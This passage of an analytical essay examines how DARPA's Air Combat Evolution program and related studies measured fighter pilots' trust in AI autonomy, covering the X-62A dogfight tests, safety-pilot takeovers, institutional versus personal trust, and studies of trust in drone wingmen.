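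The researchers varied the display and the type of handoff. The transparent display had an extra panel that showed the estimated workload and the limits that triggered a handoff, and gave aviators some control over how the automation made its decisions. The opaque display showed only the switches for each task. The automation either suggested a change for the aviator to decide on (a voluntary handoff) or made the change itself (a forced handoff). Each aviator did a ten-minute session with each combination of display and handoff.

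Vogl and colleagues concluded that the transparent display increased workload, worsened awareness, and had no significant effect on trust. They had expected it to reduce workload and improve both awareness and trust. They recommended opaque displays with voluntary handoffs as the default. But the averages in their report don't fully support this.

| Average | Opaque, forced | Opaque, voluntary | Transparent, forced | Transparent, voluntary |
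|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multitasking efficiency | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Understanding the current situation | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.82 |
| Predicting what comes next | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.54 |
| Share of looking time spent on fuel while it was automated | 18% | 12% | 33% | 14% |

Of the workload measures, multitasking efficiency showed by far the largest effect, and it was higher with the transparent display. System monitoring was the only other workload measure that differed significantly between the displays, and its scores were also slightly higher with the transparent one. Aviators' own ratings of their workload barely changed. Before the analysis, the researchers had reversed the sign of some scores so that higher numbers always meant more workload, and they may have then misread the direction of the result. Average awareness scores were mixed, because aviators understood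 the current situation better with the opaque display but predicted what came next better with the transparent one. The report is therefore weak evidence against showing pilots more information.

The result for handoffs is more consistent. Aviators scored higher on the combined measure of trust when handoffs were voluntary, mostly because they spent less time watching tasks that the automation was doing. Their questionnaire answers about trust didn't differ significantly. Vogl and colleagues assumed that less watching meant more trust, but aviators may have watched more after forced handoffs because they had to check who was doing each task.

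The experiment showed that the way a system hands over control can affect trust, since trust changed even though the researchers held the automation's reliability at 80% to 85% throughout. They described the trust in voluntary handoffs as better calibrated, but the experiment couldn't test that because it didn't show which level of trust was right.

In ACE, the pilot could take over from the autonomy at any time, which most closely resembles the Army's voluntary handoffs. The displays are harder to compare because the Army's panel showed the reason for handing a task to the automation, while SoarTech's win estimate was supposed to show how well the autonomy was performing.

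## Whether the F-16 flights earned trust, and whether trust was the main obstacle

The X-62A is a two-seat F-16 that engineers can program to handle like other aircraft, from a Cessna to a 747. The Air Force Test Pilot School flies it from Edwards Air Force Base in California. In December 2022, four ACE teams (EpiSci, PhysicsAI, Shield AI and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory) loaded software onto it to fight simulated enemies with simulated weapons. According to The Aviationist, the jet made 12 flights that month, shared between ACE and an Air Force project on longer-range combat. DARPA had planned to use small uncrewed aircraft first, but Hefron said that going straight to a full-size jet saved a year or more.

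In September 2023, the X-62A fought an F-16 flown by a human pilot. The crews began with defensive maneuvers, then flew offensive ones, and finished with nose-to-nose passes as close as 2,000 feet at 1,200 miles per hour, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon takes AI dogfighting to next level in real-world flight tests* (2024). If that was their closing speed, the jets were little more than a second apart.

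ACE made 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023, and the team changed over 100,000 lines of flight-critical software in that time. Safety pilots were aboard and could disengage the AI independently. They never had to during the dogfights, according to the 412th Test Wing, the Test Pilot School's parent unit at Edwards.

DARPA hasn't said who won, and Hefron told reporters that the outcome was classified, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. But in December 2023 Frank Kendall, then secretary of the Air Force, said that the AI "wins routinely" in crewed-versus-uncrewed tests that DARPA had briefed him on, though he added that this was "with the way they structured the test". Fortune (2024) reported that some versions of the software on the X-62A were already beating human pilots. Outsiders don't know the number of fights, the starting positions or the opponents, so they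 can't estimate the autonomy's reliability or compare it with a pilot's capability. They therefore can't apply Taylor's test of over-trust and under-trust.

### What the absence of takeovers shows

A dogfight in which nobody has to take the controls is decent evidence that the autonomy flew safely. But the 412th Test Wing's statement covers only the dogfights, and officials haven't published how many there were. Even if there were 30 independent dogfights with no takeovers, the true takeover rate could plausibly be almost 10%. The software also changed by an average of nearly 5,000 lines per flight, so a safe flight with one version is weaker evidence that the next is safe.

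The bigger problem is that the absence of takeovers is weak evidence that the pilots thought the autonomy was fighting well, because a safety pilot's job is to prevent accidents. If the autonomy is losing a dogfight safely, the safety pilot should usually let it lose so that the engineers can learn from it. An evaluation pilot in the L-29 might take over because they expected to fight better by hand, whereas a safety pilot in the X-62A would mostly do so because they expected a collision or a broken rule.

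Shield AI's *Autonomy for the World* reports that pilots on early flights found the AI too aggressive when it closed in for a gunshot. They suggested a rule tying its closing speed to its distance from the target. Engineers added the rule to the AI's training, so on a later flight the pilots were watching software they had helped correct.

The tests also had strict limits. Shield AI says a fight had to stop if the jet dropped below 10,000 feet or came within 1,000 feet of another plane. Colonel James Valpiani, then the school's commandant, told Airman Magazine (Prince, *The AI Test Force*) that the X-62A's own boundaries mean the aircraft and crew are "never really at risk", even with immature software. These safeguards are good engineering, but they give the pilot much less reason to take over.

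Wang, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Flight Testing an Optionally Piloted Aircraft*, distinguish a pilot's trust from the trust that the situation demands. The pilot intervenes when the demand exceeds the trust. Suppose a pilot's trust is 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1. Close to the ground, the situation might demand 0.8, so the pilot takes over. At 15,000 feet, with software guarding against collisions, it might demand only 0.4, so the pilot leaves the autonomy on. An observer who counted takeovers would think the pilot's trust had risen, even though it was 0.6 both times.

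Their own evidence came from about 200 hours of Canadian tests, flown from 2021 to 2023, of a light aircraft that could taxi, take off, cruise and land by itself. During takeoff and landing, the test pilot's hand hovered over the disengage switch. Two pilots and three engineers later used cockpit video and flight data to rate the demand for trust, which they judged lowest during taxiing and highest during landing. They based these ratings partly on when the pilot had disengaged the autopilot, so the ratings can't independently confirm that low trust caused the disengagements.

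No public account of the 2022 and 2023 X-62A flights mentions a dual operational task, eye tracking or a trust questionnaire. In February 2023, DARPA was planning trust-calibration flights in the X-62A for later that year, but no public source reports that they took place. DefenseScoop lists the Iowa laboratory among the organizations supporting ACE but doesn't describe any role on the F-16 flights. The later attention calibration flights were linked to Edwards, where Smith worked, but used simulated autonomy. ACE is publicly known to have measured trust only on flights where a human moved the controls or the autonomy was simulated, though DARPA may have measured it on the X-62A and kept the results private.

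### Two things that officials called trust

Technical Area 2 set out to measure trust in the sense of a pilot's willingness to rely on the autonomy. Officials also used "trust" to mean an institution's confidence that software is safe enough to fly. That confidence depends on tests, rules and the approval of people who may never sit in the jet.

Most statements about the X-62A concern institutional trust. Hefron said the dogfights were meant to establish a way of showing that AI agents can be tested safely in air combat, according to DailyAI's *DARPA tested an AI-piloted F-16 jet in human vs AI dogfight*. The Defense Department's account, quoted by DefenseScoop, describes new methods for checking that the software obeyed safety and ethical requirements, including avoiding the ground and other aircraft, following combat training rules, and firing only when the line of fire was clear. The team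 needed these methods because formal verification, a mathematical proof that software will meet its requirements, wasn't yet available for this kind of AI. The Debrief described this obedience to safety norms as ACE's progress in establishing trust.

Valpiani connected the two meanings by arguing that success in something as dangerous as dogfighting has "great potential to earn the trust of humans" in less dangerous work, according to Freethink's *Watch the first AI vs. human dogfight using military jets*. This is a reasonable prediction about people's attitudes, but the published results don't test it.

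Pilots' trust in the software can differ from the institution's confidence in it. An air force could approve software that its pilots keep switching off, or pilots could willingly rely on software that fails a safety review. Even software that passes the review and never breaks a rule could lose most of its dogfights, and a pilot who relied on it to win would be trusting it too much.

In May 2024, Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall rode in the X-62A's front seat while the AI flew against a simulated threat, and neither he nor the safety pilot touched the controls, according to the Air Force Test Center's *AF Secretary Kendall experiences VISTA of future flight test at Edwards*. After the hour-long flight, Kendall said he had seen enough to trust the AI to decide whether to launch weapons in war, Newsday reported. An hour of maneuvering may justify trusting the AI's flying, but it offers hardly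 any evidence about whether the AI can pick the right target.

The flights earned some institutional confidence. Kendall said ACE's successes contributed to the decision to go ahead with Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA), the Air Force's program to build uncrewed jets that fight alongside crewed ones. The flights directly supported a narrower step, which was letting machine learning fly a fighter within set limits with a safety pilot aboard.

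### Whether trust was the main obstacle

The first evidence for ACE's claim is that pilots won't delegate even when the machine is better. In some of the Canadian test flights, either the pilot or the autonomy rocked the aircraft back and forth, faster and faster, to measure how it responded. The pilots knew the autonomy could do this more precisely, but they accepted larger and faster motions when they were flying themselves. This looks like under-trust, although Wang and colleagues suggest that feeling in control and the stress of being thrown around may explain it.

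Lauren Reinerman-Jones, a senior scientist at SoarTech, made a similar point about ACE. She told Halldale that it is easy to assume people will use a technology, but that user acceptance "is actually a lot harder", especially in safety-critical work.

The Army study of 17 aviators complicates this argument. Ranes and colleagues found that aviators scored better when they left the automation on for longer, so those who kept it off were often giving up performance, the kind of loss that worried the people running ACE. But the aviators' stated trust didn't predict their use of the automation, so reluctance to delegate can be common and hurt performance even if distrust isn't the main reason for it.

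The military has kept spending money on trust research, so officials evidently think that the problem is real and that earlier programs, including ACE, didn't solve it. In 2023, the Defense Department set up the Center for Calibrated Trust Measurement and Evaluation (CaTE), which it runs with Carnegie Mellon University. It has also asked industry for tools to evaluate troops' trust in AI, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD issues open call to industry seeking new tools*.

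The center's own experience suggests that measuring trust is still hard. In *Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems*, Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues (2025) described its work with 114 soldiers, in exercises that ranged from a tabletop wargame to live fire with armed drones and four-legged robots. They wrote a new questionnaire for soldiers, but the answers didn't group together as answers about trust should, and they concluded that it "may not be a clear measure of trust". Soldiers would also have had good reason to distrust some of the machines. One live-fire exercise ended because all three drones had broken, and a malfunction in the armed robot meant that only four of six soldiers could finish a round of practice with it.

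ACE's staff named obstacles that had nothing to do with pilots' attitudes, including getting software to work outside a simulator. Javorsek told The War Zone in 2021 that earlier efforts had been "brittle" in this transition because some depended on quirks of the simulation. ACE handled this transition fairly well. Hefron reported no major problems in December 2022, though the jet behaved differently from the simulations in some ways. But Shield AI counted the mismatch among its most significant lessons, and the 100,000 lines of changes suggest that much work remained once the software reached a real jet.

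The other obstacle was getting permission to use machine learning, which had been "historically prohibited" because of its high risk and the lack of independent control, according to the 412th Test Wing's account of the flights. Valpiani told Airman Magazine that these algorithms cause worry because people find it hard to inspect how they work, and because the same request can produce two completely different results. The X-62A avoided part of this problem by giving the safety pilot a separate way to disengage the AI.

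A defender of ACE's claim could reply, with some justification, that the prohibition was itself a kind of distrust. Agte, Santos and Marzolf (2026), in *Building Trust in Autonomous Systems through an Alternative Test Strategy*, argue that military program managers find it easier to choose an older technology than an autonomous one, even when the two are equally mature and the older one performs worse. Their example is a system that decides when to destroy a missile that strays off course during a test. If such managers are common, institutional distrust can block useful software.

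But if "trust" includes an institution's doubts about unproven software, the claim becomes almost empty, because every new technology must overcome such doubts. It also no longer supports measuring pilots, since an eye tracker in a cockpit would not have eased the managers' doubts. Agte and colleagues' remedy was an inexpensive flight test, in which a NASA aircraft carried the system across virtual boundaries to see whether it issued the right commands.

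Even if every fighter pilot in 2019 had been eager to let software fly dogfights, ACE would still have lacked software that could beat a human in a real jet, and it would still have faced a longstanding bar on putting machine learning in the flight controls. If the software had been ready and approved but most pilots had refused to use it, ACE could still have flown its tests with a few willing crews, though the Air Force would have gained little in combat.

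Javorsek promised that fights would get harder only after pilots were confident in the easier ones, but no public source describes a level of trust that pilots had to reach before the program moved on. Shield AI's benchmarks for live flight were about performance: killing the opponent in more than 90% of offensive matches, dying in fewer than 10% of defensive ones, smoothness, and accuracy. The company did ask pilots afterward whether they could anticipate and understand the AI's decisions, which is close to asking about trust, but it used the answers to improve the software.

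Pilot trust was therefore probably not the main obstacle to getting AI into an F-16, though it could still become the main obstacle to using AI in combat. Nobody has published data on how often pilots refuse autonomy that outperforms them and how much worse they do as a result, which would settle the question.

### After ACE

DARPA has continued the work in a successor program, Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements (AIR), which extends AI to fights beyond visual range and fights involving several aircraft. In July, DARPA (2026) announced that an AI agent was flying one of a group of ordinary F-16s that the Air Force had converted under VENOM, a project that began under ACE. The pilot can switch between human and AI control. Valpiani, by then a brigadier general managing the program, said that "many hard questions remain" about the performance and trustworthiness of combat AI. Highland, who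 had led the nine-pilot trust experiment, was the incoming manager.

In the fall of 2025, students at the Test Pilot School and engineers from Lockheed Martin used the X-62A to test AI that dodges simulated missiles, in a project called Have Remy. They flew about half a dozen flights with at least five AI agents. The crew took off by hand and chose an agent and a scenario on a tablet. They took back the controls when the agent had escaped, been hit or exceeded a safety limit, according to Aerospace America. Because takeovers were a routine part of the test, the number of them would be almost useless as a measure of trust.

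Have Remy also illustrated why trust is hard to judge from a pilot's reaction. One agent, trying to turn left, banked right and pushed the nose away, so that the crew floated out of their seats before the jet dived. A flight test engineer aboard called the experience "extremely nauseating". Pilots might reasonably distrust a maneuver that no human would fly, even if it worked. A cue that discouraged them from taking over would be useful if the maneuver worked, but could get them killed if it didn't.

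The project aimed to find out whether skills learned in simulation carried over to the jet, and the participants agreed that they did. Students also gave feedback on software that monitors how closely an agent's flying matches its simulated performance, The Aviationist reported. SoarTech's cues lacked an estimate of trustworthiness that doesn't come from the pilot. The monitoring software could supply part of that estimate, but the quality of the simulated performance would still have to be assessed.

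In April 2026, AI agents on the X-62A used live infrared data to make 27 intercepts of airborne targets in eight flights, according to D'Urso's *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod* (2026). Parallel tests covered stronger rules to keep autonomous aircraft within limits that users set, according to Kohler's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*. Neither account mentions a measure of pilot trust. The Air Force had hoped to pick three research scenarios for the X-62A for fiscal years 2027 and 2028, and received more than 30 proposals, according to InternetUA's *Американський винищувач із ШІ готують до нових випробувань* (2026).

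### When the pilot is no longer aboard

Uncrewed wingmen change what researchers can measure. A pilot commanding four drones from another jet has no control stick in any of them, so the pilot can't paddle off as before. The pilot can recall a drone or give it a new order, but may do either for tactical reasons rather than out of distrust. The pilot cross-checks the drones by looking at a screen, and researchers have to work out which drone the pilot was checking.

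Pilots working with a drone are also vulnerable in a different way than in ACE's design, where the autonomy flew the jet the pilot was sitting in. A bad drone may leave the pilot without a wingman or fail to stop an attack, but its failed maneuver won't fly the pilot into the ground. Heart rate and workload may therefore respond less to the drone's mistakes. However, using a drone makes trust easier to measure in two ways, because its turns don't push the pilot's body around and there is no safety pilot in the front seat to trust instead of the software.

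Lyons and colleagues studied trust in drones with 13 experienced fighter pilots in a simulator. Each pilot supervised four drones in six scenarios, reported errors and chose one drone for a strike. One drone made errors in four of the scenarios. The researchers found no significant sign that this lowered trust in the other three, according to Dolan (2024), in *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms sheds light on the dynamics*. The unreliable drone did increase the pilots' workload.

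This is encouraging for trust calibration, because the pilots seem to have distrusted the drone that deserved it. It is also some evidence against the idea that fighter pilots distrust autonomy in general. But a study of 13 pilots could easily miss a modest effect, and Lyons warned against relying on one small study. A single score for "trust in the autonomy" was adequate for one AI in one jet, but it clearly isn't enough for a group of drones.

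*Effects of Human-Machine Interface Recommendation Accuracy on Trust* (Scielzo and Lin, 2025) reports trust measures that don't require a control stick. Fourteen military pilots and 14 people with almost no flying experience commanded four drones from an F-16 simulator while hunting for air defenses. A tablet recommended which radar signals to attack, and participants rated their trust from 1 to 5 during the mission. Average trust was 3.8 in missions where the recommendations were good or started out good, and 2.4 where they were bad or started out bad. Participants also followed more recommendations in the first group of missions.

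Scielzo and Lin concluded that first impressions anchored trust, because trust didn't change significantly when the accuracy of the recommendations changed partway through a mission. If they're right, pilots could keep relying on a drone after it starts to fail. But each mission had only five recommendations, and in the mixed missions the first three were all good or all bad. Since the early recommendations were also the majority, participants may have been judging the mission as a whole. A mission with two good recommendations followed by three bad ones would distinguish between the two explanations.

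With drones, the important decision may also come earlier. Kendall argued that AI reacts so much faster than people that "if you try to intervene, you're going to lose". If that proves true in close combat, even a well-timed warning to take over would be of little use to a pilot watching a drone's dogfight. The pilot's main decision would be whether to send the drone into the fight, so researchers would have to measure trust before the fight begins.
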